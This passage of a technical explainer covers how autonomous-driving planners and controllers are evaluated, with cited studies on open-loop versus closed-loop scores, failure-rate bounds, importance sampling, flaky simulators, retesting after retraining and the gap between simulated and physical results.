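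Eight planners are also too few to settle how well the NAVSIM score works in general. They differ in their sensors, training data and network size, and a team with a better network will probably do better on both benchmarks. A developer more often has to choose between versions of one planner. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of one planner, saved at different points in its training. The overall open-loop score and the progress score both rose with closed-loop performance, but the two collision-related scores tended to be higher for versions that drove worse. The paper suggests this is because recorded traffic doesn't react. If the planner slows down, a recorded car behind it may drive into it, whereas a real driver would brake.

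Cao and colleagues address the missing feedback by adding a second stage, which they call pseudo-simulation. Before any planner is involved, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and produce images from places where the car might be 4 seconds later. These places lie up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's position, as well as ahead of it and behind it. The planner first plans from the real images, then plans another 4 seconds from each of the prepared viewpoints. The final score is

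*s* = *s*₁ × (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + …)

where *s*₁ is the score for the first plan and each *q* is the score from one viewpoint. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are largest for the viewpoints closest to where the first plan ended. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends near a viewpoint with a weight of 0.8, from which the planner scores 1. If it scores 0 from the only other viewpoint, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The test therefore examines whether the planner can recover from roughly the position its own plan would have led to.

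Cao and colleagues checked the method against 8-second closed-loop simulations of 83 planners. The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best one-stage test. It needed 13 planner runs per scenario on average, while the closed-loop simulation needed 80. The planners received the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images, so the result supports two-stage scoring but does not test the quality of the reconstructed images.

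The researchers tested the images separately with LTF, a camera-based planner. Its score fell only slightly, from 62.3 on the real images to 61.0 on reconstructions of the same views. It then fell to 44.2 from the prepared viewpoints, which the researchers attribute mainly to the planner's difficulty with positions away from the human driver's path. A planner that uses no images also left the drivable area more often in the second stage, so flaws in the images can't be the only cause.

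Pseudo-simulation takes one to two hours to reconstruct a scene, so it is worthwhile only when many planners use the same scenes. The test covers just 8 seconds, which is too short for a slow drift or a series of missed gaps in traffic to develop. Cao and colleagues compared the method only with another simulator and do not claim that it predicts how a real car would drive.

### Matching the test to the claim

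The choice between recorded data and a closed-loop test depends on whether the claim is about the network's output for a given input or about what happens after the system acts on that output. Recorded data can support claims about the output, for example that a network detects pedestrians in real night-time images or that a converted network makes the same decisions as the original. A claim that a car stays in its lane or merges safely needs a closed-loop test. If other drivers' reactions matter, the simulated traffic must react to the car. The test should last as long as the claimed behaviour, since errors have more time to compound on a longer drive.

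Short simulations from recordings are best for narrowing down candidates, such as choosing which of 20 versions of a planner to test further. The developer should first run a few of those versions in a closed loop to check that the short simulations rank them in roughly the same order. The results for *iPad* show why choosing by the collision scores alone is risky.

Most claims about a finished product combine the two kinds, because the car has to stay in its lane using real camera images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends that research comparisons include at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic, and the same combination makes sense here. If the network passes on the recordings but the simulated car leaves its lane, the claim fails unless engineers can trace the departure to a fault in the simulator.

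## Choosing scenarios and counting failures

One closed-loop run shows how a system behaved in one scenario. Engineers need many runs to support a claim about all the roads a car will use, and what they can conclude depends on how they chose the scenarios and counted the failures.

### From operating conditions to scenarios

Engineers begin by stating the conditions in which the system has to work, which the car industry calls the *operational design domain*. For the emergency-braking controller from earlier sections, these might be city roads at up to 20 m/s, by day or night, in any weather except snow. The safety claim would then not cover a crash in snow, but engineers would still have to test what the car does when snow starts to fall.

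Requirements supply the obvious scenarios. If a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle, it needs tests at various car speeds and obstacle distances. Recorded driving adds combinations that nobody would think to write down, and shows how common each one is. Recordings contain few accidents, so engineers also do a *hazard analysis*, working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For the braking controller, they might test a slow processor in fog, since only the two together led to a crash.

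In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose recording each scenario in a fixed form that lists the system's objective, its environment, the other actors and the stressors, or conditions that make the task hard. In their example, a drone has to follow a missing person through a forested canyon while trees hide the person, gusts push the drone and the satellite signal weakens. If the drone loses the person, a tester can create a follow-up test by changing one entry, for instance by making the gusts stronger. The researchers have not yet evaluated this early design in an experiment.

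### Deciding what counts as a failure

The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run passed. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) lists common measures for driving, including collisions, lane departures, following another vehicle too closely, and *time to collision*, the time left before a crash if the car kept its current speed and course.

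Each oracle detects only the failures it measures. A lane oracle passes a car that hits a stopped lorry while centred in its lane. A collision oracle passes a car that never moves, as well as one that pulls out in front of another driver who brakes in time.

Written requirements can have gaps too. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors network traffic for attacks and has five states, from "safe" to "alert". Its two written requirements cover only three of those states. An oracle based on them has nothing to check in the other two, so the program could respond badly there and still pass every test. The researchers used recorded runs to build a diagram of how the program moves among all five states. An engineer can use it to see what the program does in the two unspecified states,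 but still has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

Comparing related runs, which testers call *metamorphic testing*, is another way to find problems that no rule covers. If adding fog makes a car drive faster, something is probably wrong even if neither run breaks a rule. People can also watch the runs, although *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that their verdicts depend on experience and can be subjective. It makes sense for them to start with the passing runs that had the smallest margins, such as the one where the braking car stopped 0.7 metres from the obstacle, and to turn any problem they notice into a written rule.

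### Catalogues, random samples and searches

Engineers can run a fixed catalogue of scenarios, draw scenarios at random, or search for ones that make the system fail. The results support different claims:

| Method | If some runs fail | If no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue | The system cannot yet handle those cases. | The system handled every case in the catalogue. |
| Random sample | The share of failures estimates the failure rate. | The failure rate is probably below a limit that depends on the number of runs. |
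| Search | The system can fail, and engineers have examples to study. | This search found no failure in the time it had. |

A fixed catalogue of scenarios is best for comparing versions, because every version faces the same cases. Each route in Bench2Drive, for example, has one hazardous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A planner that completes 95% of the routes won't necessarily handle 95% of the situations it meets on the road, because nobody chose the routes to match how often such events occur. Developers can also tune a system to a catalogue they know.

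The share of scenarios that end in failure depends heavily on the tool used to generate them. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, used eight published tools to generate scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the same simulator. Collisions occurred in 77% of the scenarios from BehAVExplor and 1.5% of those from DoppelTest. Neither figure estimates how often Apollo would crash in ordinary traffic, because each tool searches for failures in its own way.

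Researchers sometimes also choose the share of failures themselves. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 32,000 roads that search tools had designed to push a car out of its lane, then selected 6,122 so that half were failures. This balance is useful for training a program to predict failures, but it removes any information about how common failures are.

### Estimating a failure rate

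Suppose engineers draw *n* scenarios independently from a stated distribution and none of the runs fails. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 10,000-run batches would be clean. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.00047.

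Agrawal and colleagues list when to stop testing among the open problems in their field. For a random sample, the minimum number of runs without a failure is 3 divided by the failure rate the team wants to claim. To claim less than one failure in a million runs, a team needs 3 million runs without a failure, which would take one computer about 114 years at 20 minutes a run.

The bound applies only to the simulator and distribution the team used, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulator. If the distribution contained no fog, the bound doesn't cover fog. The bound is a failure rate per run. If each run covers 150 metres, about the length of a Bench2Drive route, 10,000 clean runs add up to 1,500 kilometres, and the bound is one failure per 500 kilometres.

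Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a team runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each in a deterministic simulator, *n* is 1,000 and the bound is 0.003. A team also can't fix each failure, rerun the same 10,000 scenarios until they all pass, and then claim a bound of 0.0003. The developers have fitted the system to those scenarios, so they need a new sample.

### Sampling rare failures more often

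*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenarios more common in the test than in reality and then correcting for this. The estimated failure rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × the sum over all runs of *I*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

- *xᵢ* is the scenario in run *i*.
- *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it passed.
- *f*(*xᵢ*) is the probability of that scenario in the real operating conditions.
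- *q*(*xᵢ*) is its probability in the test.

The ratio *f*/*q* is the weight of the run. If the test makes a scenario 500 times more common than it really is, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure. On average, the weighted total is then the same as in an ordinary random sample.

Suppose one scenario in 1,000 has dense fog, and the tester draws fog half the time. A foggy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a clear one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 runs, 50 foggy ones fail and no clear ones do. The raw failure rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. An ordinary random sample would need about half a million runs to produce 50 failures.

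The estimate depends on the tester knowing how common fog is. If fog were twice as common, the estimated rate would double. The clear runs add a less obvious uncertainty. The usual standard error is only about 14% of the estimate, but 500 clear-weather runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate there of up to 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. One failure in clear weather would add about 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times as much as all the failures in fog together. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester already knows where nearly all the failures are. Otherwise, the ordinary conditions need a large sample of their own.

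A search can help find those conditions, but testers usually can't apply the formula to the search's own runs. Most search tools choose each scenario based on earlier results, so *q* is unknown. Testers have to use the search results to choose a new distribution, then draw a fresh sample from it.

### When the same test gives different results

A test is *flaky* if its result changes between runs even though neither the test nor the system has changed. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA. A neural network called TransFuser++ drove the car, and the researchers counted how often it broke each safety rule. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those produced at least three different sets of counts.

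The share of scenarios that switched between passing and failing may be lower, because the researchers' definition also counts a scenario as flaky if the car crashes every time but hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others. The counts varied most for the rule against driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, and second most for the rule against hitting other vehicles, which is one of the most important.

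One of the flakiest scenarios, set on a three-lane motorway, ended differently in two runs with the same network. In one run, a neighbouring car accelerated past the test car and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In the other, the neighbouring car was still behind the test car when it changed lanes. The two cars collided more gently, and the test car recovered and finished the route.

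The repeated runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings in 217 of the 220 scenarios, which suggests that the cause is usually how CARLA sets up a scenario. Driving simulators often use game engines, which carry out many tasks in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Osikowicz and colleagues also point to a known bug in this version's collision detection, so some of the variation may come from the oracle.

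The researchers repeated the experiment in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a small network that steers from laser readings. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different counts. The scenarios and driving network also differed from those in CARLA, so the simulator may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result shows that a simulated driving test can be highly repeatable.

Apollo's collisions were not fully repeatable either. Huai and colleagues reran the 658 scenarios that had ended in a collision, nine times each. Each round of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) occurred every time. In one scenario, Apollo turned left from the wrong lane and hit a waiting car in 4 of 20 runs. A failure that occurs 20% of the time has an 80% chance of not appearing in a single run and about an 11% chance of not appearing in ten. Some of the CARLA scenarios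 that gave the same counts ten times may therefore be flaky as well.

Flakiness also affects comparisons between search tools. An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), found that rerunning the tests could change how many failures a randomised search appeared to find.

Some of the variation comes from the product itself. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times with identical settings and got varying results even without simulated sensor noise. One cause was that programs in the simulation environment exchanged messages without waiting for each other. The other was the car's motion controller, whose optimisation program does not always return the same answer. Engineers should try to remove variation that comes only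 from the simulator, for instance by fixing its random numbers and running its tasks in a set order, but the test has to include any variation the product will also show on the road.

A safety test should keep flaky scenarios, which pass on some runs and fail on others, because they may be the ones closest to failure. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky, which is reasonable when building a data set to train a prediction program. In one flaky MetaDrive scenario, the car either drove perfectly in the middle lane or moved to the right and hit the pavement. A safety report should give the failure rate for such a scenario, for example 3 failures in 10 runs.

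Repeats help teams study particular scenarios and compare versions, but they are not necessary for estimating the failure rate of the whole system. If a team draws 10,000 scenarios at random and runs each once, the 3/*n* bound still holds in a flaky simulator, because the simulator's random variation is part of each run.

### Sorting the failures

Twenty failed runs may all come from one fault, and one scenario can fail in several ways. Valle and colleagues tested a lift dispatcher and a wheeled robot, and used a clustering program to group the failures from repeated runs of the same test. They then investigated the largest group, assuming that the most frequent failure is the most critical. This rule is easy to automate, but an engineer would probably investigate a rare collision before a frequent but small lane departure.

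Failures in long tests are hard to diagnose. One lift test simulated a whole day with 6,558 passengers, only a few of whom may have mattered to the failure. Valle and colleagues shortened such tests by repeatedly cutting away the earlier part and checking whether the same failure occurred. Because results varied between runs, they ran a shortened test 30 times and used statistical tests to decide whether it still reproduced the failure. The shortened tests reproduced their failures at least as reliably as the originals and usually more so, probably because random differences had less time to build up.

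Huai and colleagues removed the variation in a different way. Apollo's planner always produces the same path from the same inputs, but the inputs it has received when it starts planning vary from run to run. The researchers recorded the messages between Apollo's programs and replayed the ones the planner had used. Every replay reproduced the faulty plan, in all 658 cases. The replay is an open-loop test, so it can confirm that a new version no longer makes the same mistake, but not that its new plan is safe.

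A second simulator can help identify failures that the first one caused. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method called digital siblings, which prioritizes tests that have the same result in two simulators. Engineers shouldn't dismiss failures that appear in only one simulator, though, because that simulator may include a real hazard that the other leaves out.

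### Testing again after retraining

When programmers change one function in ordinary code, they can trace which other functions use it and concentrate their tests there. They can't do this with a neural network, because it uses largely the same weights for every input. If developers train a network on more night-time images, the new weights also change its calculations for daylight images. In Rane's experiments, even recalibrating a converted network changed some of its decisions.

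Retraining therefore makes most of the earlier evidence about the network's behaviour out of date:

- The open-loop tests on recorded data have to run again. Engineers should compare the old and new networks' individual decisions as well as their accuracy.
- The team has to convert the new network for the product and repeat the back-to-back comparison.
- The whole closed-loop catalogue has to run again, including scenarios that seem unrelated to the new training data.
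- A failure-rate claim needs a new random sample, because the old bound described the old network.
- A search has to start again, because the new network's worst cases may be somewhere else.

When developers retrain a network, they often add earlier failures to the training data. The new network may then pass those exact scenarios without having learned to handle similar ones, so testers need variations that it has not seen. They can usually keep the results of tests on unchanged code around the network. They can usually also keep running-time measurements if the new network has the same structure and number format and runs on the same hardware.

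In a flaky simulator, one run of each version is not enough to compare them. Suppose the old network fails a scenario in 2 of 30 runs and the retrained one fails it in 7 of 30. A difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if both networks were equally likely to fail, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. The team needs more runs before it can attribute the extra failures to the retraining.

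Because full retesting is slow, researchers have looked for ways to choose the most useful tests. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their 224 tests covered seven types of vehicle and 22 driving scenarios, and took 59 hours to run. Every test passed before the updates, and the researchers recorded the margin, such as how far the car stayed above the minimum distance of 20 metres. After an update, their method first runs the tests that had the smallest margins. It can also save time by testing only one of several vehicles that behave alike.

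Over five updates, the method found 78.8% of the failing tests on average while saving up to about 3.3 hours. For some updates, it found 95.6% and saved up to about 4 hours. These savings are modest for a test suite that takes 59 hours.

Bombarda and colleagues report that the method works best for small updates, after which the tests that previously came closest to failing are still the most likely to fail. Their controller used a model of the car to predict the effect of each command and was not a trained network. Retraining a network could make it fail a test it had previously passed by a wide margin, and this method would run that test last or skip it.

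Programs that predict test results have a similar weakness. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues predicted whether a car would leave its lane and got the best results by combining the shape of the road with data on how the car drove, such as its speed and steering. Driving data are available only once a test has started, so predictions made before running a retrained network would have to use data from the old network, which may drive differently. Until someone shows that such methods work for retrained networks, it is safer to use them only to decide which tests to run first, and still run the rest before release.

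## When simulated and physical results disagree

The failure rates in the previous section all describe a system in a simulator. The difference between a system's simulated and physical behaviour is called the *reality gap*. It can cause false passes and false failures, as in the drone experiment. More runs in the same simulator only repeat these errors, so engineers need physical tests, or at least a different simulator, to find them.

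### Sensing, actuation and behaviour

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the reality gap into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. The actuation gap is the difference between how the simulated and real vehicles respond to the same command. Together they produce the behaviour gap, the difference in what the whole system does.

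The perception gap arises because a simulator calculates sensor readings from a description of the scene, so the readings leave out anything missing from the description, such as the shiny walls that confused the racing car's LiDAR. The actuation gap similarly arises from whatever the equations of motion leave out, such as a motor's delay or a steering mechanism that pulls to one side.

Engineers can measure the actuation gap separately by sending identical commands to the real and simulated vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with a small car and its simulated copy. On left turns, the real car's circle had an average radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns, the real radius was 1.14 metres, and the simulated one differed by only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns. Testing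 only right turns would have made the simulation look fairly accurate.

A large actuation gap may cause only a small behaviour gap. For example, if a car turns too sharply, a controller that measures its position can steer back. A small perception gap can matter more if it hides an obstacle until the car is too close to avoid it. Engineers therefore have to compare complete runs as well as the separate parts.

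### One small car in four kinds of test

For the complete runs, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems on indoor tracks using a Donkey Car, an open-source model vehicle. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. The end-to-end system was a neural network, trained on recordings of 50 real laps in the first room, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system, which had no learned component, grouped the depth readings into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it with conventional controllers.

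Each system drove in up to four kinds of test:

- In simulation, the sensors, car and track were all virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) tests, the real car drove on the real floor, but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
- In mixed-reality tests, the real car used its real sensors, and a program inserted virtual obstacles into their data.
- In physical tests, everything was real.

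For the VIL and mixed-reality tests, motion-capture cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second so the simulator could place its virtual car in the same position. The driving software ran on the same workstation in all four test types, so differences in computing hardware cannot explain the results. The purely simulated test was software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing because the same software also drove the real car.

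The easier course had two obstacles on straight sections. The harder one had an obstacle on a turn and another immediately after it. A third course was in a room that the network had never seen, with a cluttered background, a different floor colour and narrower lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Course | Driving system | Simulation | VIL | Mixed reality | Physical |
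|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | End-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easier | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easier course, all four kinds of test agreed. A team that compared its simulator with reality only on that course might have formally accepted the simulator for safety testing. On the harder course, the simulation made the network look worse than it was and the modular system look better. Changing the pass mark could not have corrected both errors, because a stricter mark would have made the network look even worse and a more lenient one would have made the modular system look even better.

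Simulation also erred in both directions for the same network, producing false failures on the harder course and false passes in the new room. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the false failures to the simulated images, which looked unlike the real ones in the network's training data. In the new room, the unfamiliar real background probably confused the network, while the simulation hid much of the change in background.

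This doesn't explain why the network coped with simulated images in the new room but not on the harder course. The track in the new room was simpler, with two semicircles joined by straights and two obstacles that were not back to back. The simpler layout may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

### Locating the cause

To find out why the modular system failed on the harder course, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its obstacle detection by giving the planner the true obstacle positions. They then repeated the eight simulated and eight physical runs. The physical failures fell from four to none, and the simulated car again completed every run. The planner, controllers and car were unchanged, so the failures came from perception. The researchers explain that the obstacles had appeared too late in the depth data.

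The simulated and physical paths also became more alike. The *Fréchet distance* between them fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres when the planner had the true positions. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people throughout a walk along the two paths, if each could go at any speed but not turn back. The simulated car's steering was still inaccurate, but the controllers corrected most of the effect.

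This method doesn't work for an end-to-end network, which has no separate obstacle list to replace, but comparing the VIL and mixed-reality tests can serve as a substitute. The real car drove in both, so only the sensor data differed. On the harder course, the network failed all five VIL runs, which used simulated images, but none of the mixed-reality runs, which used mostly real images. The simulated images therefore account for its false failures.

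The evidence about the network is stronger than the evidence about the modular system. If two set-ups were equally likely to produce failures, a split as uneven as five out of five against none out of five would occur less than 1% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, and one as uneven as four out of eight against none out of eight about 8% of the time. The change in the paths makes the perception explanation for the modular system more convincing than the failure counts alone would.

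### Mixing virtual objects into real sensor data

In the mixed-reality tests, the simulator drew only the virtual obstacle, as it would look from the real car's current position. A program overlaid this drawing on the camera image. For the depth sensor, the program kept the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each point, so a virtual obstacle hid whatever was behind it.

The mixed-reality results matched the physical ones on every course. On the harder course, the network's path in mixed reality was 0.30 metres from its physical path, while its path in VIL was 3.55 metres away. The modular system hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in the physical runs, but hit the other one in VIL. The paths and collision locations are better evidence than the failure counts, because a difference between two and four failures in eight runs could easily be chance.

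Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the images directly using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. In the obstacle tests, the simulated images scored 0.21 against the real ones and the mixed images scored 0.93. A high score is to be expected for the mixed images, because most of each one came from the real camera.

A harder test is whether a virtual obstacle appears where a real one would. The researchers outlined both and divided the area the outlines shared by the total area they covered. The result was 0.81 for one obstacle 40 centimetres ahead and 0.29 for two side by side at 160 centimetres. Between those distances, the average error in the depth data for a single obstacle also grew from 3 to 12 centimetres. Mixed reality is therefore less reliable for a distant hazard or one near the edge of the camera's view, such as a child about to step off the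 pavement.

Virtual obstacles make collisions harmless and are easy to move between runs, but the method still needs a real vehicle, a track and accurate tracking. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend simulation for early, broad testing, VIL for refining control and mixed reality for checking perception. They also suggest using the real vehicle to replay failures found in simulation.

Physically replaying only the simulated failures would have shown that the network could pass the harder course, but it would have missed the most dangerous errors. When the modular system failed on that course and the network failed in the new room, it was always in runs they had passed in simulation. A team should also replay a sample of simulated passes, including some chosen at random, because a wrong simulation can show a comfortable margin.

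### How far the small-car results apply

The experiment covered one model car, two rooms and three simple courses. A full-size car shifts its weight on its suspension when it brakes or turns, which a model car barely does. The simulator's images were not photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the perception gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, though the problems may be larger or smaller.

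The researchers also did few runs. In the first room, they planned at least five physical runs for each system and course and continued until at least four succeeded, so the modular system drove the harder course eight times. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the identical count in mixed reality doesn't show that the two rates are equal. Repeated simulated runs also varied less than physical ones, so eight simulated runs provide less information than eight physical runs.

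### Comparisons on other vehicles

Zhang, Caldararu and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Use of Simulation in Synthesizing Path-Following Control Policies*, asked whether simulation at least ranks controllers correctly. Their one-sixth-scale vehicle followed set paths at 1 metre per second, using satellite positioning and a heading sensor instead of a camera. They prepared four controllers in simulation and transferred them to the vehicle unchanged. One was a PID controller, and another used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly calculates the best next commands from a model of the vehicle. The other two were small neural networks, one trained to copy the MPC controller and the other to copy a person driving in the simulator.

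Each controller drove three paths five times. The controllers completed all 60 physical runs, but their tracking errors differed. The table gives each controller's average distance from the second path, along with its result in a separate simulated test. In that test, the researchers timed how long the vehicle took to return to a straight line from 100 random starts, each 1.5 to 2.5 metres to one side of the line and pointing up to 45 degrees away from it.

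| Controller | Simulated return time | Simulated path error | Physical path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 5.47 s | 10.4 cm | 10.3 cm |
| Network copying MPC | 6.58 s | 5.7 cm | 27.3 cm |
| PID | 6.59 s | 7.1 cm | 31.7 cm |
| Network copying a person | 9.37 s | 17.3 cm | 66.3 cm |

In simulations of the path itself, the network that copied MPC ranked first and MPC third, but MPC was best on the physical vehicle. Simulations from random starts predicted the physical order correctly on the first two paths. On the third, PID and the network that copied MPC swapped places, as might be expected from their nearly equal return times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulating the three paths was too easy a test because the vehicle never strayed far enough to challenge its controller.

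A simulation can rank controllers correctly and still understate their errors. If the requirement had been an average error below 20 centimetres on this path, all four controllers would have passed in simulation, but only MPC would have passed in the physical test. The gap was not limited to neural networks, since the PID controller's error more than quadrupled. The simulation supplied the exact position and heading, but the researchers did not isolate how much this contributed to the gap.

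Sometimes the simulated and physical systems differ because of a software setting. In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) tested a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusted a drone's speed commands to counteract wind. The drone was about 1.25 metres across. They made five physical flights and recreated each in simulation, estimating the wind from how the drone drifted while hovering. The real drone strayed about twice as far from its planned path as the simulated one. The researchers considered this potentially acceptable where the drone had more than 2 metres of free space on either side.

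Coursey and colleagues then compared the distribution of each measurement in the two sets of flights and found a clear difference in the drone's orientation. The real autopilot turned the drone to face its next waypoint, while the simulated drone kept a fixed heading. Changing the flight mode in the simulation could remove this difference, but improving the simulated physics would not. Comparing measurements one at a time is an easy way to find such mismatches, although it doesn't show how much of the extra deviation the flight mode caused.

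Full-size comparisons face similar practical problems. For *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control* (2023), García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues drove an automated Citroën C4 in real traffic and recreated its journey in the CARLA simulator. CARLA had no C4, so they used a Toyota Prius with similar characteristics. A difference in steering could therefore come from the simulator or from the change of car.

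García Daza and colleagues measured similarity with two kinds of correlation, which show whether two signals rise and fall together. If the simulated steering angle were always half the real one, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. A team that relies on correlation should also report the size of the errors.

### Whether simulators agree with each other

Physical tests are expensive, so researchers often compare one simulator with another instead. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, a path planner for cars. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and used basic steering equations, while the detailed one calculated LiDAR readings and modelled the car's physics more fully.

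The two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these scenarios passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both, which is fewer than one in ten of those that failed in at least one. The researchers chose the scenarios by both random sampling and a search for failures, so these percentages do not describe ordinary traffic.

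The difference also affected searches for failures. In one scenario, a slower car cut in front of Autoware Mini. Six searches in the simple simulator ran about 610 tests each without finding any failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about 320 tests each and found 129 failures on average.

Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple simulator only for scenarios where the predicted probability of agreement was high enough. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But when the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. The method is useful for finding faults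 quickly, but a pass in the simple simulator is weak evidence of safety.

Simulators with similar capabilities can disagree too. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a network that steered along the same 70-metre road in three driving simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The researchers tested three networks, all trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar images are not an obvious explanation. Of the failures they found by searching in one simulator and then checked in the other two, on average only 47% recurred every time.

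Some of these disagreements may come from flakiness within a single simulator. To allow for this, *Simulator Ensembles* repeated each checked test five times and required all five runs to fail, but this also excluded real faults that appear only occasionally.

Searching in two simulators at once raised the share of failures that recurred in the third to 70% on average. The best pair depended on the driving system. When BeamNG and Donkey both reported a failure, it recurred in Udacity's simulator 99% of the time for one network but only 25% of the time for another. A team therefore can't assume that a pair of simulators that is reliable for one network will be reliable for the next.

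Disagreement between two simulators shows that at least one is wrong about the physical vehicle, but both can also be wrong when they agree, because they may leave out the same thing. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping network's failures on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either one alone. This supports combining simulators, but the twin can have errors of its own. Udacity's simulator and Donkey both use the Unity game engine, and simulators that share software may share its faults.

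### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some simulators are partly neural networks. One kind of network reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions and renders it from new positions. Another generates scenes that nobody recorded, or makes a conventional simulator's images look more realistic. A third predicts how a vehicle or robot will move.

More realistic images could reduce the false failures in the small-car experiment, where the simulated images looked too different from the real ones. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that generative methods can add visual flaws or invent details, and take extra computing time. Improving the images also leaves the actuation gap unchanged, so a simulated car with the wrong turning radius would still turn too sharply.

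In Cao and colleagues' study of pseudo-simulation, a camera-based planner scored almost as well on reconstructed images as on real ones of the same views. This comparison is useful because it measures the effect on the planner's decisions rather than just how similar the images look, but it covers only places where the camera had been. In a closed-loop test, the car can leave the recorded path, and the reconstruction must fill in surfaces the camera never saw, such as the far side of a parked van. There is no real image from the new position for comparison unless a team drives the same street again, say 2 metres to one side, and even then only buildings and other stationary objects would match.

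Learned models of motion have a related weakness. Singh's experiments with a simulated walking robot showed that such a model can predict well on average and still be unsafe to train in. Neither Singh nor Cao and colleagues compared closed-loop results with those from a physical vehicle or robot, so their measurements do not show how often a learned simulator gives a false pass.

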